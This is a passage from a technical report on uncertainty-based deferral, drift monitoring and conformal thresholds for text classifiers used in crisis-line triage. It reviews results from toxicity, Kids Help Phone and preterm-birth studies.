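| Share of comments that are toxic | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Model accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 90.4% | 97.5% |
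| AUC for toxicity | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Error ranking, area under the precision–recall curve | 0.405 | 0.358 |
| Error ranking, AUC | 0.923 | 0.941 |

The AUC for toxicity fell from 0.973 to 0.780. Accuracy still rose, because toxic comments were almost four times less common and most harmless comments are easy to recognize as harmless. A program that never flagged anything would have been more accurate than the model. The paper's text gives a larger fall in AUC, about 0.28, and describes toxic comments as more common on the news sites, but its results table and dataset counts contradict both statements.

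The improvement in Brier score, from 0.055 to 0.025, is equally misleading because it doesn't show that the model's probabilities got better. Giving every news comment the same score of 0.025, the overall share of toxic comments, would also have produced a Brier score of 0.025. A crisis service that tracked only accuracy and Brier score could therefore see both improve in a month when fewer high-risk people wrote in, even though the model was missing a larger share of them.

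The error ranking measures how well uncertainty separates the model's wrong decisions from its right ones. The precision–recall version, which plots review efficiency against the share of all errors found at every review rate, fell from 0.405 on the Wikipedia comments to 0.358 on the news comments. A random order would score about the same as the model's error rate, which fell by roughly half, from 0.077 to 0.037. The AUC version, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, rose slightly. Uncertainty therefore still ranked the model's errors about as well as before, and reviewers would have found fewer errors per comment largely because there were fewer to find.

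That is more encouraging than the fall in AUC for toxicity, but it doesn't show how well the ranking identifies misses, which is what a crisis service most needs to know. Both versions of the error ranking count false alarms and misses together, and at least 120 of the 372 errors per 10,000 news comments were false alarms. The ranking could look good because most false alarms had scores not far above 0.5, even if many of the missed toxic comments had scores near zero.

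Kivlichan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to associate particular words or dialects with toxicity and make confident errors as a result. It might flag a slur that a group has reclaimed or a reply that condemns abuse. A risk classifier could similarly learn to rely on explicit statements about suicide and confidently miss someone at risk who describes a plan indirectly.

### Ensembles, dropout and distance awareness

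Kivlichan and colleagues compared the plain model with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten BERT models, a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), and an ensemble of SNGP models. SNGP changes a single network by limiting how much each layer can stretch or squeeze distances, so that texts that differ at the input still differ inside the network. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training examples. An unfamiliar message should therefore have a score closer to 0.5.

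| Method | AUC for toxicity, Wikipedia | AUC for toxicity, news | Error ranking, Wikipedia | Error ranking, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.973 | 0.780 | 0.405 | 0.358 |
| Dropout | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.402 | 0.371 |
| Ensemble | 0.974 | 0.785 | 0.405 | 0.348 |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 | 0.775 | 0.416 | 0.366 |

*Error ranking is the area under the precision–recall curve.*

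The choice of method mattered far less than the shift to news comments, which lowered the plain model's AUC by 0.19. On those comments, the best alternative scored only 0.005 higher than the plain model. The ordinary ensemble separated toxic from harmless comments slightly better than the other methods but was the worst at ranking its own errors. Dropout was the best at ranking its errors on the news comments, but it never produced the highest combined AUC, because that measure also depends on the quality of the model's unreviewed decisions.

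These results don't show whether disagreement between networks is a good reason to defer, because p(1 − p), like predictive entropy, depends only on the average score. An ensemble or dropout could help only by changing that average.

Changing the training objective helped more than changing the uncertainty method. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies easily, which here are mostly harmless comments. Training with it raised the plain model's AUC on the news comments to 0.801 and its accuracy on the Wikipedia comments from 92.3% to 94.8%. By the formula for team accuracy, reviewers working at 40% efficiency would have to check about 6% of all comments to add the same 2.5 percentage points.

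Focal loss also pushed the plain model's scores away from the observed frequencies. The model's expected calibration error on the news comments rose from 0.013 to 0.197, which would make a threshold based on the consequences of each decision useless until the developer recalibrated the model. With SNGP, the error was only 0.018. For a service that relies on calibrated scores, this lower calibration error is a better argument for SNGP than its error ranking.

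### How uncertainty methods cope with other shifts

The comment benchmark followed a broader comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which covered images, text and online advertising. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set. Ensembles held up best on most tasks. Good calibration on familiar data didn't guarantee it on shifted data. For the advertising model, temperature scaling worsened the Brier score on shifted data.

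For the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups by topic. They then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups, so none of its possible answers was correct. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about these posts than about familiar ones. Two methods that need less computation, because they apply dropout or Bayesian weights only to the last layer, gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network. Popat and Ive also made only the last layer Bayesian in their dementia study, so their results on familiar transcripts may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

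In a crisis service, the risk categories usually stay the same while the language changes, which is a different problem from a new topic. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested this kind of shift with a multilingual BERT model that classified sentences as simple or complex. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was about 0.83 on familiar material and 0.68 on texts from other sources, some of them in new languages. On familiar material, leaving out the most uncertain 10% of sentences raised the score from 0.81 to 0.85. On the other texts, the gains were smaller and less stable, and methods based on distance from the training data sometimes lowered the score. Monte Carlo dropout remained comparatively effective, but it took about 21 seconds per test run, compared with 1.6 seconds for the model's ordinary probabilities. The study didn't include ensembles.

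The loss can be much larger. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to find the names of people, organizations and places in US financial filings. Its confidence separated correct from incorrect extractions with an AUC of 0.922 on other filings, but only 0.633 on financial news and 0.615 on tweets about general topics. A confidence threshold that worked well on filings would have been not much better than random at selecting extractions from news and tweets for review.

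When a small language model in the same study kept only the 40% of filing sentences it was most confident about and deferred the rest, the share containing an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On financial news, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model kept a small share of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of the sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure identified a usefully large group of reliable sentences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system should check for a severe shift before it applies any threshold to individual predictions.

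Work on images has found cases where deferral does harm. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images. The gain shrank to zero as the researchers degraded the images, and for the most overconfident models, leaving out those predictions eventually lowered accuracy. Those models were then right more often about the images they deferred than about the ones they kept.

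*ShadowTransfer* (2026) describes one way this can happen. When models that detect shadows in overhead images were applied to unfamiliar cities, their confidence fell sharply for correctly detected shadows but hardly at all for false alarms. If the least confident detections were sent to a reviewer, more of them would then be correct. Whether text classifiers behave the same way is an open question, but a crisis service could check by comparing how scores change for confirmed high-risk cases and for false alarms.

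*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" as the data shifts further from what they were trained on. The paper measures the gap between a model's accuracy at each level of coverage and the accuracy it would achieve if it deferred all its errors first. The gap widened as photographs became more corrupted, and when a model that detects cancer in tissue images was tested on slides from a different hospital.

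These results suggest that the stable error ranking on the news comments was a favourable case. The comments were in the same language as the training data, the task was unchanged, and most comments were harmless and easy to clear, which makes an error ranking look good. A crisis service can't assume that new users will resemble the old ones as closely, and the Kids Help Phone trial described below shows what happened on a real crisis line.

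### One threshold for a mixed population

A shift can also affect only some of the people who use a service. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used one small model to classify news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa. They set a single confidence threshold for all the languages, meant to limit wrong automatic labels to 10% of articles. The threshold met its target on average. In Somali, however, the system deferred only 9.5% of articles and mislabeled 20.5% of the rest, so nearly 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong label.

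With a separate threshold for each language, 94.4% of the automatic Somali labels were correct, but the system had to send 43% of Somali articles to a person, compared with less than 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles. The average had not shown the errors or the amount of review required to prevent them. A few hundred labelled examples per language were enough to set the thresholds, provided they came from the same kind of text the system would process in use.

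The same study included tweets in two languages that the model had never seen in training. With the shared threshold, the model still labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets without human review. Only 34% and 38% of those labels, respectively, were correct, about the same as guessing among three categories. Oromo still met the 10% error limit because wrong labels made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets. A service that reports errors as a share of all messages could miss this failure, so it should also report the error rate among unreviewed messages, separately for each language. When each language had its own threshold, at least 95% of the tweets in each of these two languages needed human review, which amounts to not using the model for them.

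## Later conversations and different users: the Kids Help Phone silent trial

A crisis line's users and their language change over time, even if the service never applies its model anywhere else. In *The FAIIR Tool*, Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier for Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people, on conversations that took place after those in its training data. Average performance fell only slightly, but performance changed more for some categories. The researchers did not use the model's uncertainty to send cases to human reviewers.

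### Tagging conversations at Kids Help Phone

After each text conversation, Kids Help Phone's responders choose one or more of 19 issue tags, such as Suicide, Self Harm, Grief or Prank. FAIIR (Frontline Assistant: Issue Identification and Recommendation) suggests these tags to reduce paperwork and help responders recognize issues, not to decide whom they answer first.

FAIIR combines three Longformer models, which are transformers designed for long texts. Many conversations are longer than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and BERT can process only 512. The researchers trained FAIIR on 422,385 conversations from January 2018 to February 2023 and tested it on another 140,795 from the same period. FAIIR assigns a tag if its score is above 0.25.

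Each transcript begins with a sentence stating the conversation's priority. A separate algorithm, owned by Crisis Text Line, sets this priority and raises it if the person's first message contains any of 56 English or 73 French words. In the development test, FAIIR found 93% of the high-priority conversations that responders had tagged Suicide, but only 84% of the medium-priority ones. Together with the overall figure of 87%, these rates imply that about four in five of the missed suicide conversations had medium priority. Obadinma and colleagues report little variation between priority levels, which is true of average recall across all tags (0.80 and 0.81). For suicide, however, FAIIR missed a larger share of the conversations that the keyword algorithm had also given lower priority, so it would be a weak backup for that algorithm.

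### Results on later conversations

In a silent trial, a model runs on a service's live traffic, but nobody acts on its output. The service then compares the predictions with what its staff recorded. Since the staff don't see the predictions, the model can't influence the labels used to judge it, and its mistakes can't affect anyone's care.

A silent trial can expose failures that tests on older data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants, whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was obstructed and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

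Performance fell much less in Kids Help Phone's trial, which covered 84,832 conversations from February to September 2023. On average, recall fell from 0.81 to 0.79 and precision from 0.58 to 0.57. The table compares these averages with the results for several tags.

| Tag, at a threshold of 0.25 | Precision, development | Precision, silent trial | Recall, development | Recall, silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
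| Suicide | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Self Harm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Seeking help for someone else | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Did Not Engage | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Testing the service | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Average over conversations | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In one version of the paper's results, the silent-trial averages for thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 appear to be swapped. Lowering a threshold can add tags but never remove them, so recall can't fall. The higher recall, 0.79, must therefore belong to the 0.25 threshold, and the results for individual tags confirm this. The paper's discussion describes the same small change more loosely, as declines of less than 6.3% in precision and 7.9% in recall.

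Averaging over conversations gives common tags the most influence. If each of the 19 tags counts equally, precision falls from 0.47 to 0.43, a larger drop than in the published average. A service that cares most about one rare tag needs to track that tag separately.

For the Suicide tag, the same threshold produced about 59 false alarms for every 100 correct flags in development and about 69 in the silent trial. This increase could have happened without the model becoming worse at recognizing suicide risk, if a smaller share of conversations involved suicide. For example, a drop from 20% to 17.5% would lower precision by about this much even if the model treated both kinds of conversation as it had before. The AUC for the tag fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Precision is more worrying for the "Did Not Engage" tag, which became more common and so should have had higher precision.

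The trial provides little evidence of how well FAIIR would perform after a major change. It covered one service for less than eight months, and some of its 57,031 users had probably also contributed to the training data. Obadinma and colleagues describe the data as batches of recent conversations, so the models may not have run in real time. Performance was reported as a single average for the whole period, which can't show whether it was declining towards the end. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, by contrast, researchers tallied a hospital model's silent predictions month by month, for 1,052 admissions over six months.

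The trial also did not test deferral. FAIIR used three models to make its tags more accurate, and nobody checked whether the models disagreed more often about the conversations that FAIIR got wrong. Vector Institute, which developed the tool with Kids Help Phone, still listed frontline use as a future step in *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025).

A fixed set of tags can also hide changes in what people write about. Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, expanded Kids Help Phone's list from 19 tags to 39 after consulting responders. They then used a language model to describe conversations in its own short phrases. These phrases included subjects missing from the longer list, such as forced marriage and the burden of caring for a relative. FAIIR could assign all its existing tags correctly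 and still miss a new problem like these. Badawi and colleagues have yet to assess whether their method remains stable as young people's language changes.

### Forty hard conversations

Kids Help Phone usually has only one responder tag each conversation, and nobody checks the tags. To test how reliable the recorded tags were, Obadinma and colleagues asked 12 trained responders to review 40 difficult conversations. Half were chosen at random from conversations with at least four tags. The rest included ambiguous conversations, some that seemed to have the wrong tags, and some where FAIIR confidently disagreed with the recorded tags.

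Six responders reviewed each conversation. Three saw FAIIR's suggestions, and three chose tags without seeing them. The second group agreed more with FAIIR than with the recorded tags:

| Compared with the experts' own choices | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIIR's tags | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Recorded tags | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Some of the errors FAIIR seemed to make with high confidence may therefore have been mistakes in the records. But the figures can't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers deliberately included conversations that seemed to have the wrong tags. That choice favoured the model in a comparison with those tags.

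Reviewers who saw FAIIR's suggestions agreed with them 90.9% of the time. Vector Institute's summary wrongly attributes this figure to the silent trial. The agreement rate is much higher than the precision of 0.62 in the blind review, partly because accepting a plausible tag is easier than thinking of it independently. The reviewers may also have deferred to the model. A service that wants an independent check should therefore ask reviewers for their own assessment before showing them the score.

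### What the subgroup figures can show

As with the news articles in African languages, a model can perform well on average but fail a small group. If one group makes up 95% of high-risk people, and a model finds 90% of that group but only 40% of the other 5%, its overall sensitivity is still 87.5%.

Obadinma and colleagues checked whether FAIIR's performance differed between demographic groups, using an optional survey that 14% of service users had completed. The F1 score was similar across groups, with a standard deviation of at most 0.024 within each category (gender, sexual orientation, identity and ethnicity). They concluded that FAIIR performed equitably across all the groups.

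| Group | Conversations | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5,955 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Male | 1,236 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Trans female | 32 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| European ancestry | 2,376 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| African or Caribbean | 134 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Deaf | 17 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| First Nations | 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The lowest recall, 0.73, comes from ten conversations with people who identified as First Nations. Recall was 0.88 for the 74 conversations with people who gave their ethnicity as Indigenous, so the lower figure may be due to chance. These results also average over all the tags. If 8 of the 32 conversations with trans female users involved suicide and FAIIR found 7 of them, the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 98%.

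Obadinma and colleagues also cite a p-value below 0.001 as a sign that the groups' results match the overall result, but such a small p-value is normally evidence of a difference. People who fill in a survey after a crisis conversation may also differ from those who don't.

### How deferral can widen the gaps

Deferral can lower a model's average error rate while helping some groups much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They formed groups by combining the correct label with a feature that models tend to misuse as a shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, even though they are the ones who may still need treatment.

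Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models deferred more cases. In a task on the logical relation between two sentences, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst group. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. Monte Carlo dropout and a plain confidence threshold gave similar results.

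To explain this, Jones and colleagues assign each case a margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Deferring cases below a confidence threshold removes those with margins near zero, leaving the confident correct answers and the confident errors. If the model has learned a misleading shortcut, many of its errors in the affected group have margins far from zero, so they are not deferred.

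The table shows an invented example with three groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width but different centres. The model defers every case where its probability for the chosen answer is below 0.88.

| Group | Errors per 100 cases without deferral | Cases deferred per 100 | Errors left with the model | Error rate on cases the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 30 | 0.6 | 1% |
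| B | 31 | 62 | 7 | 18% |
| C | 60 | 67 | 23 | 68% |

In group C, the error rate among the cases the model decides rises from 60% to 68%. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions of this kind, a stricter threshold lowers accuracy if the model was already wrong about more than half the group. High-risk people who describe their intentions indirectly could form such a group on a crisis line. This is a realistic possibility, because the model for Sahar's chats missed about half of escalated cases.

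If the reviewers are right, deferral still reduces group C's uncorrected errors from 60 to 23. But it sends reviewers only 62% of that group's errors, compared with 91% of group A's.

Jones and colleagues found that they could reduce the problem by training models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the error in whichever group the model currently handles worst, instead of the average error. Deferral then improved accuracy at similar rates in every group. However, the developer must know which group each training example belongs to. A crisis line could group examples by the language people use, but Kids Help Phone's survey covers too few users to group them by demographics.

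Later studies mostly support the warning but disagree about the remedy. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that deferral reduced errors but did not make outcomes more equal between groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence thresholds defer cases from the smallest subgroups most often. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that limits the error rate in every group, but groups with more errors receive fewer automatic decisions.

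The choice of confidence score also matters, and no score has proved best everywhere. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used photographs to compare the gap between a model's two strongest answers with the strength of its top answer alone. On pictures of birds, switching from the gap to the top answer's strength cut the largest shortfall in a group's coverage from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. On a more varied collection, the same switch increased errors in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate if the model decided fewer than 25 of that group's cases. That rule would have left FAIIR's results for deaf and First Nations users blank.

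A group that is deferred more often may be better off if deferral brings a prompt human assessment, but longer waits can disadvantage the group even if the deferral rule doesn't refer to ethnicity or disability. Using examples from consumer credit and criminal justice, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that such a rule may amount to unlawful discrimination under UK law. They think it is legally safer to show the human decision-maker every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, but they don't know whether this leads to better decisions.

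### Detecting change after launch

A successful silent trial shows only that the model worked during the trial period, so a service also needs to keep monitoring the model once it is in use. Little has been published on how to do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems, found limited evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

The weekly review rate is the easiest warning sign to track because it requires no labels. Kids Help Phone's trial covered roughly 2,500 conversations a week. If a service of that size normally sends 10% to reviewers, chance alone would keep the weekly number between about 220 and 280 in 19 weeks out of 20. The actual number will vary more because people may write several times and a local event can affect many users at once. The service should therefore base its warning limits on past weeks. A service that always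 reviews the most uncertain 10% would have to track the threshold score instead, since its review rate is fixed.

Neither measure necessarily reacts to confident misses, so the service also has to check people the model has cleared.

A random audit does this without relying on the model's own uncertainty, but it has to be large when misses are rare. If a share m of cleared cases are misses, an audit of n cases finds at least one with probability

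1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n must be about 3/m.

| Misses among cleared cases | Audit needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Weeks at 100 audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 6 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 |

By the same arithmetic, if an audit of 300 cases turns up no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. With 2,250 cleared conversations a week, that would be more than 20 missed people a week.

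Detecting a change in the miss rate takes even more audits than finding one miss. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, and the service audits 4,500 cases. It would expect 9 misses at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more misses, it has about a 79% chance of detecting the doubling and a 4% chance of a false alarm. At 100 audits a week, this would take 45 weeks.

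The service can find misses sooner by auditing more of the cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose it expects 4.5 misses a week, 3.5 of them among the 250 highest-scoring cleared cases. Auditing those 250 would find an average of 3.5 misses a week, compared with 0.5 from a random sample of 250 cleared cases. But the service must still audit some of the lowest-scoring cases, or it will never find the model's most confident misses.

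If the model only changes the order of a queue, responders provide another check. They eventually talk to most of the people it cleared, so the service can compare the responders' risk assessments with the model's scores every week. These assessments contain mistakes, as the 40 conversations showed, and are missing for people who leave before anyone answers. But they cover far more cases than any realistic audit could, so an audit can concentrate on checking the assessments.

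When the scores no longer match the observed risk, the service can recalibrate the model on recent conversations. These must include randomly chosen cleared cases, because deferred cases alone can't show whether low scores are still accurate. The service should then recalculate the review rate, since recalibration may move many people's scores across the threshold.

Changing a threshold just to reduce false alarms is riskier. After the expert review, Obadinma and colleagues raised FAIIR's threshold for the Suicide tag from 0.25 to 0.3. In the silent trial, this raised precision from 0.59 to 0.62 but lowered recall from 0.87 to 0.85. For every 100 suicide conversations, the change produces about eight fewer false alarms and two more misses. This may be sensible for paperwork, but it is a poor choice for triage if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

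Recalibration also can't repair a model that no longer ranks people by risk. When the kidney model failed this way, the researchers had to correct for the changes in the patients and images instead.

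## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee: conformal triage for preterm birth

An audit can show how many high-risk people a model has missed, but only afterward. Conformal prediction sets the threshold beforehand so that the error rate stays within a limit the service has picked. It works with any classifier, but if the classifier is poor, people have to review most of the cases. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji and Oyewusi, 2026) provides an extreme example. The model predicted preterm birth no better than chance, and the system came close to its 90% target only by deferring 72.7% of cases.

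### From scores to prediction sets

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of n labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier.

1. For each calibration case, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high result means that the model did badly.
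2. The developer chooses a permitted error rate α, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value q.
3. For a new case, the system outputs every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. These labels form the prediction set.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, α is 10%, and the value in position 900 is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A message with a risk score of 0.05 gets only the label "lower-risk", one with a score of 0.9 gets only "high-risk", and one with a score of 0.3 gets both.

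On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct label. Researchers call this share coverage, but "set coverage" is a clearer name because it distinguishes it from the share of cases that the model decides itself. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Its result is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions among the other 999, and in 900 of those positions it is no higher than q.

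A set with both labels is a natural reason to defer. A set can also be empty if q is below 0.5 and neither label has a high enough probability. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sends both kinds of case to a person.

### A separate guarantee for high-risk cases

When high-risk cases are rare, a guarantee for all cases together does almost nothing to ensure that the high-risk ones are caught. If 5% of messages are high-risk, a system that labels every message "lower-risk" has a set coverage of 95% and misses everyone in danger. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found a milder imbalance when it applied conformal prediction to a GPT model's forecasts from intensive care notes. Set coverage was above 90% overall but well below that for patients who survived.

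The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, so that only high-risk cases determine when a set includes the label "high-risk". Suppose a service has 99 high-risk calibration cases and permits a miss rate of 10%. Position 90 in the sorted list is the tenth-lowest risk score, say 0.04. A new high-risk message is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions among the 99 scores. Ten of those positions are below the tenth-lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

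The service can limit false alarms in the same way. If it has 999 lower-risk cases and permits false alarms for 10% of them, it sets the threshold at the 900th-lowest risk score among those cases, say 0.30.

| Risk score | Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.04 | lower-risk | clear |
| 0.04 to 0.30 | both labels | defer |
| above 0.30 | high-risk | flag |

This resembles the band from the unequal-cost rule, except that its limits come from permitted error rates instead of costs. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, because only their order matters.

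The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the service might have collected. For nine in ten such sets of 99 cases, the true miss rate would be between about 5.6% and 15.4%. To be at least 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 10%, the service would have to use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth.

A crisis service would probably want a much lower limit than 10%. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 99 high-risk cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the lowest score among them. With fewer, every set would have to include the label "high-risk", so the model couldn't clear anyone. In the telehealth study, 0.55% of all messages were crises, so finding 99 in a random sample would mean labelling about 18,000 messages.

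A guarantee on the error rate for one class does not limit the error rate for the other. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a toxicity model on harmless comments alone, so that it would flag no more than 10% of them. The model caught 70% of the toxic comments, but the method set no limit on how many it could miss.

### Predicting preterm birth from uterine signals

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen can record the electrical activity of her uterus. Researchers have hoped to use these recordings to predict preterm birth (birth before 37 weeks), and earlier papers reported AUCs from 0.80 to 0.97. Adetunji and Oyewusi suspected that leakage explained some of this success. Developers often cut each recording of about 30 minutes into shorter segments. If they then divide the segments at random, parts of one woman's recording end up in both the training and the test data. A model can score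 well by recognizing the woman's recording, without learning anything that would help with a new patient.

The study used 300 recordings from a hospital in Ljubljana, 38 of them (12.7%) from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth. The researchers described each recording with 92 features, such as the strength and main frequency of the signal, and trained a logistic regression model on them. They kept all the data from each recording together in every split. They used separate parts of the training data to fit the model, to calibrate its probabilities with Platt scaling, and to set the conformal thresholds.

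The resulting AUC was 0.493, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.467 to 0.520. The Brier score was 0.115, slightly worse than the 0.111 that always predicting 12.7% would give. The study doesn't show how much leakage inflated the earlier results, because it reports no figures for segments divided at random. The signal may still contain useful information, since a deep network in earlier work reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the same database when each recording's segments were kept together.

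Crisis services face the same risk of leakage, since many people write more than once, as they did in the Kids Help Phone trial.

### What a weak classifier costs

Adetunji and Oyewusi set a separate threshold for each class, with a permitted error rate of 10%. Set coverage was 89.7%, almost exactly on target. But 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes, and such a set can't be wrong. Among the 27.3% with a single answer, 62.4% of the answers were correct. The two parts add up to the published figure:

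0.727 + 0.273 × 0.624 = 0.897

Answering "term" every time would have been correct for 87.3% of the recordings. That is a fairer comparison for the 62.4% than the paper's, which makes the figure look respectable by describing it as 4.9 times the prevalence of preterm birth.

A model with no information would have produced much the same results. Its scores would have the same distribution in both classes, so a threshold that wrongly excluded "preterm" for 10% of preterm births would also exclude it for 10% of term births. The other threshold would exclude "term" for another 10% of each class. The system would give a single answer in 20% of cases and defer the remaining 80%. Half of those single answers would be correct, and set coverage would be exactly 90%.

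Better models defer fewer cases to human reviewers. The table assumes that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, and that the service allows false alarms in 10% of lower-risk cases.

| AUC | Lower-risk cases deferred, 10% permitted miss rate | Lower-risk cases deferred, 1% permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.70 | 61% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 60% |
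| 0.95 | 5% | 40% |

The krisenchat classifier had an average AUC of 0.89. By this estimate, people would have to review well over half of all lower-risk conversations for a model of that quality to keep misses to 1%. More information about each person can reduce the amount of review. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, adding clinical details to the recordings let the model give a single answer more often at the same target.

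The preterm birth study doesn't report how often its prediction sets included the correct answer for preterm births, although a class-specific method is supposed to guarantee this. About 10 in every 100 cases received a wrong single answer, and only 12.7 in every 100 were preterm, so the share of preterm births given the single answer "term" could be almost anything up to 80%. If the scores were pure chance, the published figures would imply a share of about 18%, nearly twice what the method permits. The study had 38 preterm births to divide between training, calibration and testing, so each threshold for that class must have depended on very few cases.

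Prediction sets also do little to help reviewers with the cases they receive. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how coverage guarantees relate to decision makers' goals. In triage, every deferred case comes with the same two labels, so reviewers would still need the risk scores to decide which cases to read first.

### Limiting errors among accepted answers

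Another approach limits selective risk instead of set coverage. Dong and Shinnou (2026) did this for question-answering language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. For each candidate threshold, they counted how many calibration answers the system would accept and how many of those were wrong. From those counts, they calculated an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the data. For example, 3 errors in 200 accepted answers is a rate of 1.5%, but the 95% bound is 3.8%. The system uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

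Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested what happens if a developer skips the bound and picks the loosest threshold whose observed error rate meets the limit. With 200 simulated calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, because a search through many thresholds tends to find one whose observed error rate is low by chance. An exact bound, corrected for the search, prevented this in every trial, but at a limit of 5% it allowed the model to decide almost no cases. Even a model that made no errors would have had to accept at least 149 of the 200 cases to qualify.

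Dong and Shinnou's strongest model got 16.8% of the questions wrong on a test of common sense. With the error limit set at 10%, it answered 86.5% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. With the limit at 5%, it answered 66.1% and got 4.4% of those wrong. For a weaker model with an error rate of 41%, the method found no acceptable threshold for the 5% limit in any of 100 random splits of the data. In that case the method reports that the limit can't be met, which is more useful to a service than a threshold that doesn't work.

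A threshold that barely qualifies may be unreliable. For another model, the method found a threshold for the 5% error limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because splits without a threshold count as successes. The proof also assumes that the developer fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and uses a stricter confidence level to account for trying many of them. The experiments instead tried every observed uncertainty score as a threshold at the ordinary confidence level, so the proof doesn't fully cover them.

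Selective risk counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a crisis service would do better to limit the share of high-risk people among those it clears. The calibration set would then need at least as many cleared cases as the audits described above do.

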